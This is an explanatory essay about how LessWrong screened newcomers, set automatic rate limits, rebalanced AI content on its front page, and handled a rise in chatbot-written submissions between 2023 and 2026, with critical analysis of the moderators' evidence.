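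Other events may have brought people in too. Lightcone also worked on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk from MIRI that became a bestseller in 2025. A reader of the book or of AI 2027 could easily have gone to LessWrong to see what its members thought. To divide the growth among these causes, Lightcone would need to publish how many visitors came from each, and some would still be impossible to trace. If a chatbot recommends LessWrong and the user types the address into a browser, Google Analytics can't record the recommendation.

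Even a modest number of such visitors could matter to the moderators, because people who ask a chatbot where to discuss an idea about AI already have something to post. They would probably make more submissions per person than people who follow a link from a news story.

### 2026, and whether visitors stayed

Outside estimates for early 2026 show no sign of a collapse. Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates traffic to other people's websites, ranked LessWrong 38,129th in the world in January and 33,916th by April. A lower number is better, but a site's rank also depends on its competitors' traffic, and the company had not checked its estimates against LessWrong's own data. The average visit shortened from 3 minutes 47 seconds to 3 minutes 20 seconds but stayed at about three pages.

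That last figure allows a rough estimate of how often people came back. If visits in 2025 were also about three pages long, 22 million page views would mean about 7.3 million visits, an average of fewer than two for each of the 4.2 million users.

A small group of regulars raises the average. If 10,000 people visited 200 times each, they would account for 2 million visits, leaving about 1.3 visits for each of the others. On those assumptions, most of the people and programs in the yearly total came only once. But some of the apparent one-time visitors would be regulars who had changed phones or cleared their browsers, and Similarweb may count visits differently from Google.

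Lightcone could use its own records to check whether the newcomers of 2023 stayed, for example by counting how many of the people who opened accounts that spring were still active a year later. Outsiders could use the open dataset of LessWrong posts to see how many of that spring's first-time authors posted again, but they would miss everyone who only read, voted or commented, and everyone whose first post the moderators had refused.

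## Moderators' records: how newcomers were screened from 2023

LessWrong's moderators already read a newcomer's first post before it went live, but they approved nearly anything readable or sincere. On 4 April 2023 Raemon announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that the team would moderate more heavily, especially new users who had come for AI rather than for the site's standards of argument.

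Raemon began a list of the mistakes he kept seeing in newcomers' posts about AI. Some newcomers proposed to make AI safe by building one that does nothing. He called this a very expensive rock, since other people would still build AIs that act. Others wanted to give an AI an instruction that sounds helpful in English, without explaining how to make it follow the instruction even approximately. Several argued that alignment was hopeless. Raemon did not strongly disagree, but he found their arguments confused. The list is one moderator's impression, and nobody counted how many submissions made each mistake.

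He compared the site to a university, which has room for undergraduates as well as professors but does not admit everybody. A first post was therefore something like an admissions essay, and it should make its intended audience and main point clear in about three sentences. Fiction and long manifestos would probably fail, because a moderator with many submissions to read could not judge them quickly.

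Posts about AI would get closer scrutiny simply because there were so many. Raemon advised people whose posts had fallen short to read for about 16 hours, spend another four thinking about one question they couldn't yet answer, and then write up the result. He was happy to lose anyone who seemed confused and was unwilling to put in those 20 hours. He also meant to be stricter with first posts from people seeking help with depression or a mysterious illness. He felt bad about this, but said the site could not help them all and that such posts had warped the community in the past.

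### A scale from spam to top researchers

How much stricter would the moderators be? Ruby, the lead administrator, sketched a scale in notes that he wrote on 12 April and posted eight days later:

| Level | Contributions at this level |
|---|---|
| 7 | Come from the very top researchers |
| 6 | Come from aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people |
| 5 | Seem novel and interesting |
| 4 | Do not ask beginners' questions |
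| 3 | Do not seem very wrong or confused |
| 2 | Are mostly well enough written, or at least earnest |
| 1 | Come from humans |
| 0 | Are spam |

Until then the moderators had approved anything at Level 2 or above, often downvoting it themselves if they thought it poor. Ruby now expected to require a level between 2.5 and 4, and to go higher if a much larger wave of newcomers arrived.

That range gives moderators a lot of discretion. A clear, sincere post asking why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI would have passed at Level 2 and would fail at Level 4. At Level 2.5, which Ruby did not define, a moderator could accept or reject it.

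Ruby admitted that he had not put much thought into the scale, which combines several qualities that do not always occur together. A badly written post with a new idea would be at Level 5 for novelty and below Level 2 for prose. A commenter raised another difficulty with Level 4, pointing out that asking a basic question, being unaware of the basics and criticising the basics are different things, and that informed criticism of the basics is very valuable. Ruby strongly agreed.

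The scale also shows that in April 2023 it was still safe to assume that people wrote what they submitted, since human authorship was the easiest test after spam. Two years later, moderators often could not tell whether a person had written a submission, and the site needed separate rules for machine-written text.

### Why the bar depends on volume

Ruby treated moderation as a sorting task in which moderators can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a contribution. Because their judgement is imperfect, a lower bar lets in more poor contributions and a higher one keeps out more good ones. He argued that the right balance depends on how many newcomers there are.

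As an example with invented numbers, suppose regular members write 25 good posts a day and moderators wrongly accept 10 percent of newcomers' poor submissions. If newcomers submit 20 poor posts, two get through and make up 7 percent of the day's 27 posts. If newcomers submit 200, 20 get through and make up 44 percent of 45 posts, even though the moderators are just as accurate. To get back to 7 percent, the moderators would have to accept only 1 percent of the poor submissions, and if they were that strict they would also reject more good ones.

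But if good submissions also increase tenfold, a strict rule that refuses three in ten of them will turn away ten times as many good posts as before. If each poor post did the same harm and each good post the same good at any volume, the best threshold for accepting posts would not change.

Ruby's conclusion therefore needs a further reason, and he suggested two. The newcomers might be worse on average than earlier ones, now that AI was in the news. The harm might also grow faster than the number of poor posts, because regulars can teach the site's habits to a few newcomers but not to many at once. Both are plausible, but Ruby offered no measurements of either.

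Users disagreed about the second. One said they seldom replied to posts because they would probably be explaining something obvious to anyone who had read the Sequences, and that they would comment more if the bar were much higher. Another pointed out that most posts already received almost no comments, so a stricter filter might reduce discussion further.

The numbers that spring were far below 200 a day. After a couple of weeks of checking newcomers' comments, the moderators were rejecting about nine a day, along with a few posts, and finding only two or three comments a day that met the bar. Moderation took a couple of person-hours a day, according to Raemon's reply to *LW account restricted* (2023), a newcomer's post about coming under a limit. That was a burden for a small team that was also writing the software, but much of the case for a higher bar was based on what the moderators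 expected to happen next. The 2023 influx then subsided, and the next large increase in poor submissions came largely from chatbots.

### What the moderators proposed and what they built

In the announcement, Raemon promised two changes within a day or so. The first was to hide new users' comments until a moderator had approved them. This was in place later in April, when Raemon wrote *Rate limiting as a mod tool* (2023). Moderators were checking each comment from newcomers and mostly not letting them comment freely until they had written at least one reasonable comment. The delay matters more for comments than for posts, because an argument may be over by the time a moderator approves a comment on it.

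The second was a minimum karma for voting, probably between 1 and 10. This would have stopped people with new accounts from immediately influencing what everyone else saw. It is unclear whether the staff ever introduced it. LessWrong's *New User's Guide*, published the following month, explains voting but mentions no minimum.

The rejected content page took a month to finish. Raemon first tried to improvise one with the existing software, but gave up after five minutes because he could only make a newcomer's post visible by approving its author. The team opened the page on 4 May 2023 and explained it in *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023).

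Before that, the moderators could approve a weak post and leave it to the voters, but then many people would waste time on it, and it would still turn up in search results. If they blocked it instead, nobody outside the team would know what they had refused or why. The new page let anyone check their decisions. Users who disagreed could write to the team, raise the case in the monthly open thread or publish a post about it.

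Moderators usually attach a reason. They choose from a set of standard messages, write their own, or do both. They use one standard message, for "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", to ask for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence or engagement with earlier discussion. Other messages cover muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction, missing "rationality basics", and blog posts that the author has copied to LessWrong without adapting them to its readers.

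The staff thought the new system should make newcomers less afraid to submit something, because the worst outcome was now a rejection with some feedback rather than downvotes from a crowd. They still advised starting with something short, so that nobody would write thousands of words only to learn of a serious problem at the beginning.

The moderators relied on open threads for beginners' basic questions about AI. Ruby had considered refusing all introductory material about AI, but he disliked the idea of a complete ban. He also considered a "101 Friendly" label for posts on which beginners could comment, and a wiki of arguments for and against common positions. The *New User's Guide* directs beginners only to the open threads, where it says the bar is much lower.

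The guide was the clearer statement of standards that Raemon had promised in April. According to the guide, after approving a user's first post or comment, moderators watch the next few submissions before giving full approval. They also review anyone whose karma turns negative. If someone seems to be making the site worse, moderators can warn them, limit how often they post, or impose a temporary or full ban.

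Ruby acknowledged in the guide that the newcomers who least needed his advice would worry about it most, and that those who needed it would probably ignore it. A commenter on the moderators' warning to first-time authors similarly said that the comparison with a university application would have made them put off posting for too long. Raemon shared this worry, but after a week he saw no obvious drop in the number of people submitting posts.

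Users suggested several ways to let newcomers in without diluting the main site. One described Sons of Sam Horn, a baseball forum that let anyone write in a loosely moderated "Sandbox" and invited the best contributors to become full members. Another proposed an open section of the Alignment Forum for newcomers' writing on AI, so that LessWrong could concentrate more on rationality. Ruby was wary of separate sections because an earlier version of LessWrong had been divided into "Main" and "Discussion", and he believed that people had developed bad habits in using them.

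### Limits tied to votes

The staff had been using rate limits for some months before April 2023. They rarely imposed even temporary bans because they considered them so serious, and Ruby thought they had moderated too little as a result. A rate limit lets someone continue at a slower pace and show that they can do better. Ruby also warned that some limits amounted to 80 percent of a ban without feeling that way to the moderator.

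At first moderators set each commenting limit by hand. They reviewed fairly new users whose last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma, including the vote that users automatically give their own comments. To avoid review, a typical newcomer needed an average of about half a point per comment from other people. If the comments also seemed weak to the moderator, the user was limited to one comment a day.

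Raemon wanted to go further and start everybody at one comment a day and one post a week. Upvotes would soon lift the limit, and downvotes would bring it back. Someone who kept attracting downvotes might eventually be allowed only one comment a month. The team introduced a milder version for newcomers in June 2023, along with other automatic limits. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) gives the rules as they stood in January 2025, including these:

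| Who comes under the limit | What they may write |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma of 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
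| Recent karma of −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 post a week |

"Recent karma" is the total that other people's votes have given to a user's last 20 posts and comments. The rule about the number of downvoters is meant to prevent one angry person from silencing someone. Most of the limits based on recent karma do not apply when people comment on their own posts, but the first two limits in the table do.

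One unpopular comment can be enough to trigger a limit. For example, a member with 400 karma might have scored +1 on 19 of their last 20 comments and −20 on the other. The total is −1, so if at least three people downvoted any of the 20, the member may write only one comment an hour. Because the total is below 2, the limit of three comments a day applies as well.

The time covered by those 20 comments varies too. One user complained that the software told them to slow down even though their last 20 comments went back months. Others noticed that the limits encouraged bland comments, since a user could escape a limit by writing comments that nobody would vote on until the unpopular ones dropped out of the last 20. Raemon knew about this and planned to deal with it only if people started doing it.

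He was more concerned about a flaw in counting downvoters. People who write a lot collect a few downvotes even when readers generally like their comments, so an active user may already have reached the minimum number of downvoters. A single strong downvote from an opponent could then trigger a limit. In a later edit to the post, Raemon wrote that the team had no measure good enough to avoid such mistakes, and that the escalating limits would now apply only to users with negative total karma. However, the published list has no such condition for the limit of one comment a day at −5 recent karma.

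The EA Forum later adopted the same automatic limits, partly because new users were posting a lot of weak AI-generated material. Its moderators expected to adjust the thresholds for their own site.

### The complaints of 2024

On 4 April 2024, exactly a year after Raemon's announcement, a user posted *What's with all the bans recently* (2024), which listed more than a dozen people who had been rate-limited, including the user. Many of the limits had apparently begun together and covered the same three weeks. The user had asked the moderators which comments were the problem and, by their own account, received no examples. They thought it unfair to punish people under a new rule without warning, especially people who were clearly trying to contribute.

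A moderator said the team was experimenting with a new way to find problem users. As the moderator remembered it, the software flagged anyone whose negatively scored comments from the past year had received five downvotes from members with more than 1,000 karma. A person then reviewed the case. Users limited by hand saw no explanation when they tried to comment, and the moderator conceded that the team should perhaps have added one.

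Habryka, who heads LessWrong, defended the decisions. He cared more about how people's contributions affected the site than about whether they were trying. He argued that limiting people whose comments were unremarkable could still help readers find better ones. He thought the team owed established users an explanation and a chance to argue back, but mostly did not owe this to new users. He admitted that the team had not given the established users on the list enough of a chance to respond.

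He also no longer expected feedback to help much. He had spent many hundreds of hours advising individuals and found that a second or third round of feedback rarely improved anyone's contributions much. He made exceptions for teenagers and people still learning English, who often get better with time.

Another member recalled that in 2009, after they had received many downvotes, people told them to read the Sequences closely and with some reverence. The member did so and was glad, but felt it had made them less kind in some ways to people very different from themselves.

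### Groupthink, gatekeeping and lost talent

Raemon raised an obvious objection to screening in his first announcement, writing that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". If moderators can reject a newcomer's criticism of the site's views as poorly argued or out of date, members may stop hearing when they are wrong.

In their draft reply to rejected authors, the moderators wrote that they tried hard not to reject submissions just because they disagreed with them. They advised critics to address people's reasons for a view as well as the view itself. One user wanted the moderators to say more plainly that they welcomed challenges to basic assumptions and objected only to repeating arguments that members had already answered many times. Habryka later said he applied a substantially higher standard before limiting people who disagreed with him than people who agreed.

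Some evidence supports these assurances. Holden Karnofsky's critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was for a long time LessWrong's most upvoted post. The user who complained in 2024 had expected the wave of limits to follow people's opinions about AI, but found plenty of people on the list who shared the site's alarm. But Karnofsky was not an obscure newcomer, and the claim about the listed users' opinions rests on one aggrieved user's reading of their comments.

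Raemon's description of voting suggests a subtler bias. He wrote that good posts usually do well whether or not they agree with the majority, but that weak posts usually get some upvotes if they agree and some downvotes if they disagree. Because votes determine the automatic limits, a mediocre writer who agrees with everyone can keep posting at the same pace while an equally mediocre dissenter has to post less often, even if moderators are fair. Raemon accepted that one could reasonably question the upvotes for weak posts that agree, but he trusted the karma system overall.

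A user called Portia, who also worked in academia, objected to the site's double standard. Members complained that universities ignored them for lacking degrees and publications, but demanded that newcomers master LessWrong's own canon first. Portia argued that newcomers often knew useful things the regulars did not, and that the canon was less accessible than academic knowledge because it was long, scattered and partly out of date.

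Ruby replied that it depended on the proportion of newcomers. When there are few, members can explain things to them, but the site could not have half its posts written without regard for what the community had already worked out. He added that academic publishing works only because editors don't accept everything. Another member said they did not care about academic recognition at all. Portia apologised for the tone of the original comment but stood by its substance, having seen each side call the other's barriers elitist and its own a guarantee of quality.

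Ruby's answer explains why a site might need a barrier, but not why LessWrong should use this particular one. Universities publish their entry requirements and course lists, whereas Raemon had admitted in the announcement that LessWrong's "basics" were not well indexed, so moderators sometimes saw that a comment lacked them but couldn't say where to find them. The *New User's Guide* and the standard rejection messages partly remedied this.

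Vladimir Nesov, another user, worried that a rule based on someone's worst comments could remove people whose best comments are exceptional, while keeping cautious and unremarkable users. He wanted newcomers to be able to write several comments straight away, and to be limited only if they then received downvotes or no upvotes.

Nesov also proposed that the team test any rule on the earliest comments of users in good standing who had started commenting in the previous three or four years. A good rule would almost never have blocked anything these users wrote, at the speed they wrote it. If no rule could pass, Nesov thought the team should drop automatic limits and let high-karma members vote to limit particular newcomers.

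The moderators ran some tests of this kind. Raemon reported in *Rate limiting as a mod tool* that some people whom most members would call good users had received downvotes on their first few comments. He doubted that this mattered much. He guessed that promising newcomers would see that the site had standards and try to meet them, perhaps losing a day or so. He said he would change his mind if they turned out to give up.

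The team tested its limits only on users who had stayed, so the test cannot show how many newcomers would have given up under them. Everyone tested had joined under the older, looser rules and persisted despite any early downvotes. To find out whether limits drive good people away, the team would need to compare similar newcomers with and without them, for example by applying the stricter limit to a random half for a few months. Raemon did not say how many users the team had tested or how many of them its rules would have slowed down, so there is no published figure even for the part of the question that past data could answer.

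### How often were the moderators wrong?

Ruby, one of the moderators, wrote in April 2023 that he had already made mistakes and that other people had caught some of them. Another moderator, Raemon, reread the posts of the newcomer who wrote *LW account restricted*, was not sure he endorsed the limit, and removed it. The newcomer's comments seemed mostly fine, and the warning had been largely a template. Raemon reviewed the case after the newcomer wrote a public post about the restriction, which someone less confident or under a stricter limit might not have done.

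The automatic rules also made mistakes. Raemon read the recent comments of one user who had complained about the rules and said the system probably should not have been limiting that person. A staff member was surprised that another user had to wait seven days between comments after a single exchange, and called such a harsh limit quite bad.

The only published rate is for the 2024 flagging rule. Moderators reviewed the cases it found and imposed some limit in 60 percent of them, so by their standards the rule would have been wrong about two times in five if it had acted on its own. The moderator who gave the figure thought the rule's record so far was not amazing. However, the 60 percent only shows how often reviewers agreed with a flag they had chosen to use, not whether the users deserved the limits.

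Rejected submissions are easier for outsiders to judge. Soon after the page opened, one reader went through it and came away with more respect for the moderators. The rejections included an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky, and a submission from someone who heard voices at night. The reader also found long, mediocre stories about AI and many beginners' questions. No one in the discussion that followed named a good submission that the moderators had rejected.

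That is mild evidence that obvious mistakes were rare, but it was one person's reading of the first few weeks. Even if someone checked 100 randomly chosen rejections and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, with nine comments rejected a day, moderators would reject about eight good comments a month.

Most people who discuss moderation on LessWrong are people who were admitted. LessWrong's *LW Moderation*, an index of posts on the subject, lists 21 comments on the post that introduced the rejected content page, 35 on the one about automatic limits, and 419 on an August 2025 post about banning a long-standing user. Hardly anybody knows a newcomer whose first comment never appeared, whereas established members have friends and opponents who will argue about their treatment.

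The few newcomers who described the experience disagree about it. One found the downvotes and criticism of their first posts jarring, and said they would much rather have had a clear rejection and some friendly advice. Another user, who was put under a limit in 2023, returned a year later to say that it had made them stop taking part and that better conversations were happening elsewhere.

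## Changes to the front page: attempts to balance AI with other subjects

Screening newcomers could keep weak AI posts off LessWrong, but it could do little to balance AI with other subjects, because many of the AI posts were good. The staff had started working on that balance in 2022, months before the moderators raised their standards for newcomers. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, the staff member who had counted the posts gave two reasons for concern.

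One concern was that a front page full of AI might put off people who had other things to contribute. The staff member thought LessWrong had benefited from having varied people think about varied subjects, although the benefit was hard to describe and the site probably wouldn't lose it immediately. The number of posts on other topics had held steady, which fits that guess.

In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) described publishing an essay first on another forum, DSL, because LessWrong's important readers "want to read new insights on AI" and not stories about a writer's children. Hashem also feared that LessWrong would hide writing that did not look impressive. The moderators approved the essay, and Hashem admitted that this rather undermined the argument.

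The other reason was that people working on AI need rationality. The problem of AI involves hard philosophical and political questions that people tend to reason about badly, and nobody yet knows how to solve it. The staff member believed that LessWrong could add its culture of careful reasoning to a mostly confused public debate. At least one prominent AI researcher disagreed that rationality was the key.

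### Old essays for new readers

The staff first took measures that did not depend on what members were posting. They compiled the Sequences Highlights, a selection from the Sequences that a newcomer could read in a weekend. They also built software to rotate recommendations for the site's best series of posts. In 2017 they had tried rotating these by hand but kept forgetting to change them. For a time, they limited the random recommendations from the archive to posts about rationality and world modeling.

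The staff also commissioned a writer to turn the PDF handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops, into a series of posts over about a month. The staff member called this an "emergency injection of rationality", but commissioning posts was too expensive to do often.

Asking members for more rationality posts was also a problem, because the staff member thought much writing of that kind was ungrounded. The staff member most wanted to read people whose serious thinking had led to serious accomplishments, but those people were increasingly working on AI. For world modeling, the staff member suggested that newcomers explore how one small part of the world works, or that experts explain their own fields, as someone had recently done with container logistics.

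LessWrong's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* still recommends the Highlights to newcomers as a place to start. The staff have not published figures on how many people finished them, or on whether those who did wrote better posts about AI.

### How a tag boost changes a post's rank

In 2022, readers could already raise or lower the rank of posts with any tag on their own front page, but the setting was easy to miss. One user, who had been on the site since the beginning, suggested the feature in reply to the staff's post and was delighted to learn it existed. In January 2023 the staff put a row of filter buttons above the list of latest posts. A reader could hide a tag's posts, rank them as if they had half their karma or 25 more points, or choose another value.

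The staff also changed the default ranking to give 10 extra points to posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling, unless the reader had already set their own filters. Defaults matter because, as Ruby wrote in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* (2025), very few users adjust settings even when they would like the result better.

The software adds the 10 points to a post's karma before it allows for age, so of two equally old posts, the one with the higher adjusted karma ranks higher. The table compares the default bonus with a multiplier of 1.5, which the site does not use by default, for four invented posts of the same age:

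| Post | Actual karma | With 10 points added | With karma multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor rationality post | 15 | 25 | 22.5 |
| Minor AI post | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Popular rationality post | 75 | 85 | 112.5 |
| Popular AI post | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In each pair, the AI post starts with a third more karma than the rationality post. A fixed bonus and a multiplier both lift the minor rationality post above the minor AI post, but only the multiplier does the same for the popular pair, because a fixed bonus matters less as karma rises.

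The bonus also keeps a post visible for longer. With the same illustrative constants as before (a = 1.5 and b = 2 hours), a post with 10 karma takes 14 hours to sink to a certain score without the bonus and about 23 hours with it. A post with 100 karma gains only about one hour. The default boost therefore helps most when a post has few votes so far, as nearly all new posts do, and does little to stop a very popular AI post from staying at the top.

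Multipliers also have drawbacks. A post with zero karma stays at zero whatever the multiplier, and a post at −1 drops to −5 if a reader has set a multiplier of 5 on its topic. One commenter pointed out that this would hide an unpopular post from the person most interested in its subject. Another replied that the software could ignore multipliers for posts with negative karma.

Large fixed bonuses distort the order in a different way. If a reader who wants only alignment posts gives each one a bonus of 1,000 points, a post with 10 karma counts as 1,010 and one with 100 counts as 1,100, so their order depends almost entirely on age. Multiplying alignment posts' karma by 100 would also bring them to the top but would preserve the tenfold difference between these two.

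The site ended up multiplying a post's karma by values below 1 and adding values above 1 to it. According to *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, the staff would have preferred multipliers for both but did not think the change was worth the work.

### Tagging by a language model

A boost works only if posts are tagged by subject. When people did all the tagging by hand, delays could make a rationality essay miss its bonus during the hours when it most needed votes. In January 2023 the staff gave the first round of tagging to an LLM, whose decisions appear in each post's tag history under the account name TagWrong.

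The staff were impressed by its accuracy but gave no error rate. It applied only the core tags, because the staff lacked good examples for training it on others. An old post may lack an "economics" tag, for instance, because someone decided that the tag did not fit or because nobody considered it. A model trained on such posts could learn to leave out tags that belong.

Even accurate tagging cannot fully separate AI posts from the subjects the staff wanted to promote. Under the staff's guidelines, a post specifically about AI should not also be tagged World Modeling, but a post tagged both AI and Rationality still gets the 10 points. This serves the staff's second aim, better reasoning about AI, more than their first.

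### Did the boost work?

The staff have not published any measurement of the boost's effect. They described it as a signal and a reminder of the site's values. When a commenter predicted that such boosts would not be enough in the long run, a staff member agreed but thought a small indication was better than nothing. The default was still in place in June 2024.

Monthly post counts could not answer the question, because a boost changes what people see and affects what they write only indirectly, if at all. The staff could have given the boost to a random half of visitors and compared which subjects each half opened. The EA Forum, which runs on the same software, came somewhat closer to this. Its team tested moving posts about the effective altruism community into their own section of the front page, and published the results in *Design changes and the Community section*. A commenter objected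 that comparing engagement before and after a change can't show what caused the difference.

### Why not move AI to the Alignment Forum?

Several people asked the LessWrong staff to separate AI posts more completely by moving them all to the Alignment Forum. The staff member who wrote the 2022 post answered that the Forum would then no longer be a selection of the best work. The staff member added that the move would not change what LessWrong's members were thinking about, and that AI was the reason for much of their interest in other topics.

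One user made a more detailed proposal in reply to the January 2023 changes. Anyone could post on the Alignment Forum, people who posted about AI on LessWrong would be encouraged to post there too, and the Forum would keep its standards by promoting only the best work. The user thought that people interested only in AI might then stop using LessWrong over time. Without such a change, the user expected LessWrong to turn into a second Alignment Forum. The staff had already discussed opening the Forum to everyone but did not yet think it was the right strategy.

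The staff's answer addresses their second concern better than their first. If AI researchers need LessWrong's habits of reasoning, sending them to another site would make them less likely to pick those habits up. But a visitor who leaves because the front page is all about AI is reacting to the posts shown there, regardless of what members are thinking about. A separate section could help such visitors even if every AI author stayed. Ruby had some sympathy with these readers, and said in LessWrong's FAQ that he was "advocating strongly" for an easy way to filter out Alignment Forum posts.

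### A different page for each reader

The recommendation engine the staff introduced in 2024 made the balance of subjects harder to define. Half of a logged-in user's list depended on what that person had read, so two users could see very different proportions of AI posts. The default boost still affected the other half, which was ranked by karma and age. In *Take the wheel, Shoggoth!*, Ruby acknowledged that members would lose the sense of all reading the same "newspaper", and that discussion might spread across more posts. The staff's published trial results did not cover whether users saw or read less about AI.

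In May 2025 Ruby announced a personalised feed, which later replaced the list of recent comments on the front page. It mixes posts with comment threads, short notes, events and saved items. Ruby promised to explain how the feed chose what to show and to give readers control over the mixture. He wanted to judge it by how much substantial reading it led to, and perhaps by asking users whether they regretted the time spent. He also admitted that he had an incentive to make the feed addictive, because donors like to see activity rise and he would get credit for a successful feature.

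A personalised feed could help readers find good posts on neglected subjects, but it could also show more AI posts to people who click on them. Some users objected to any personalisation. One had valued the old list of comments for its variety and felt constantly manipulated by a feed chosen by an algorithm.

The staff tested the feed against the old list on separate groups of users, then released it to everyone without reporting the results. In December 2025 Habryka still thought the feed showed him too many old posts and too little recent discussion.

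### Inkhaven: adding writers

All of these changes except the CFAR series rearranged or recommended existing writing. Inkhaven, a residency held in November 2025, added a lot of new writing in one month, which makes it the closest thing to an experiment. It also avoided the cost of commissioning posts, because the writers paid to attend and the programme nearly covered its expenses.

About 212 of the month's 748 posts came from Inkhaven. They averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for the others, and took 11 of the top 20 places. The staff concluded that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as any other to reach the top 20. By their figures, it was about three times as likely, since 5.2 percent of Inkhaven posts got there, compared with 1.7 percent of the others.

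According to *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* (2025), the number of posts rose by 57 percent from 477, apparently the total for October, and the number of words by 45 percent. The main contributors to the increase were 21 people with an official role in the Inkhaven programme and three others who imitated it. Most of the residents published on the newsletter platform Substack instead.

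The higher karma does not show that a month at Inkhaven made people write better. *The Inkhaven Residency* encouraged applications from people who had already written a post or two with more than 100 karma. The organisers did not expect residents to publish on LessWrong, so writers could put their most suitable pieces there and the rest elsewhere. LessWrong staff, who already had an audience, wrote 21 percent of the Inkhaven words on the site. The participants also knew one another, which may have brought them some votes.

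October is also an awkward month for comparison because an online challenge called Halfhaven ran through October and November. Its 23 participants wrote an average of 13.1 posts each, according to *Halfhaven Digest 6 retrospective*. Any posts they published on LessWrong would have raised the October total and the number of "other" posts in November.

It is hard to tell from Inkhaven whether the site could attract more writing on subjects other than AI, because the staff did not publish a breakdown by topic and residents were free to write about AI. One user who compared the top posts of September and November found the later ones much broader and more inspired, and thought the site had felt "corporate" before. This is some evidence of greater variety, but only from one reader's comparison of two short lists. Sorting that autumn's posts by subject and following the same writers into the spring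 would show whether the mix of subjects changed and whether the change lasted.

The extra posts may have drawn some attention away from other writers. The median karma of posts by non-participants fell from 16 to 13, though part of that drop could be ordinary monthly variation. Before the programme, the organisers had doubted that LessWrong was ready for 30 more posts a day. Inkhaven added about seven a day, and one reader still found the month tiring and was "extremely glad" when it ended.

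## Rejected submissions: what chatbots sent to the site

In June 2025, LessWrong's moderators were rejecting about eight posts a day that looked as if a chatbot had written them. That was slightly more than the Inkhaven residency would add each day five months later. Few readers noticed the rejected posts, because they went to the page for rejected content instead of the front page.

In December 2025 the staff reported that new content coming to the site had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the rules on AI writing. They had rebuilt the moderators' review screen, modelling it on the email program Superhuman, and this had cut processing time by about 40 percent. If that means 40 percent less time per submission, a tripled volume would still leave the moderators with 1.8 times as much work as before (3 × 0.6).

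### How many submissions?

The staff published the monthly number of rejected posts only as a chart. The best figures for 2025 come from a discussion that Raemon started that July. He wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing themselves as case studies of discovering an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to an LLM. A colleague's table showed a lower average for June, about eight a day, but it was rising and had once been below one. Comments, which the table left out, added another 80 that month, for a total of about 320 submissions, or just under 11 a day.

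Raemon found even this hard to reconcile with his own experience. Each morning's queue usually held about 30 users and often about 60, and he felt the team rejected more than half of them, probably more than three-quarters, as machine-written. Three-quarters of 30 would be over 22 a day. He suggested that he might be mixing up different kinds of submission, and that the team often put off reviewing the queue, so several days' submissions built up. The June figure could therefore be too low by a factor of about two if it is meant to cover every kind of machine-written text.

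Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, took 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year and ran them through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 16 percent of the new users' submissions from 2024 and 74 percent of those from 2026, a rise far too large to be chance. The share of all new users' 2026 submissions that it would flag is probably between 63 and 83 percent. For established users, the flagged share rose from 3 to 6 percent, a difference of about three posts that could easily be chance.

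These shares fit the staff's statement that new content had more than tripled. About 84 of every 100 submissions from new users in 2024 appeared to be human-written. If newcomers still wrote 84 themselves in 2026, and those made up 26 percent of the total, the total would have grown to about 323 and the machine-written submissions from 16 to 239. The staff were writing in 2025, so the dates do not match exactly, but the agreement suggests that newcomers were writing about as much as before and that chatbots supplied nearly all of the growth.

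In March 2026, a newcomer read the moderators' comments on the rejected content page to learn what to avoid, and was surprised by how many posts they had turned down as LLM writing (*A letter to the Editor*, 2026). Users of the EA Forum made a similar complaint. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, one of them went through a day's 14 posts, said that most days were now like that, and suspected that bots were opening accounts and posting on their own. Another user asked for examples because they hadn't noticed any such posts in their own feed.

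### From awakened chatbots to amateur experiments

In July 2025 Raemon described submissions from people who believed that their chatbot had become conscious. Their evidence was usually a transcript in which, Raemon thought, the user had prompted the chatbot into playing a newly awakened AI. One reader who had been through this said afterwards that they had named the chatbot and come to see themselves as the author of a brilliant theory that would win human rights for machines.

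Other people believed that they and a chatbot had made a scientific or philosophical breakthrough, not necessarily related to AI. One student, for example, submitted a new system of ethics that drew on set theory and psychology. The student said that the ideas were their own and that chatbots had done the writing. The student also cited "stress tests" by the latest versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, which the system had reportedly survived, as evidence that it worked. The moderators rejected the submission under their rule against work that relies heavily on an LLM.

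A third group of submissions were ordinary essays, with no grand claim, that a chatbot had written for someone. The moderators object to these mostly because of their quality. In early 2026, for example, a LessWrong user argued in a comment that the site should judge a text by its quality, not its origin, and added a version by Claude Opus 4.6 that the user estimated had taken a tenth of the time. Raemon replied that the user's own paragraphs contained details that helped him think about the problem, while the Claude version mentioned the need for "a signal of epistemic quality" without addressing how to get one. Another reader reported that their eyes "glaze over" at the same place. The user reread the Claude version, agreed with them, and conceded that "is it substantially AI" was a reasonable stand-in for "is it low-quality", at least for now.

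About eight months after his first post, Raemon reported far fewer awakened chatbots and more submissions that looked like research. A typical author had spent months with ChatGPT running experiments on a small model, such as removing one of its parts to see whether some behaviour disappeared. The author would admit to having a degree in another subject but claim to have checked the work in good faith. These reports sounded plausible at a glance but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators could not agree on whether a couple of them were legitimate.

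That is a harder problem than a manifesto about recursion, because LessWrong has always accepted some mediocre work from people who are learning. One user pointed out that feedback helps students improve but is wasted on a chatbot's output. A bar low enough for students would therefore also admit a lot of chatbot text, and a higher bar would exclude both.

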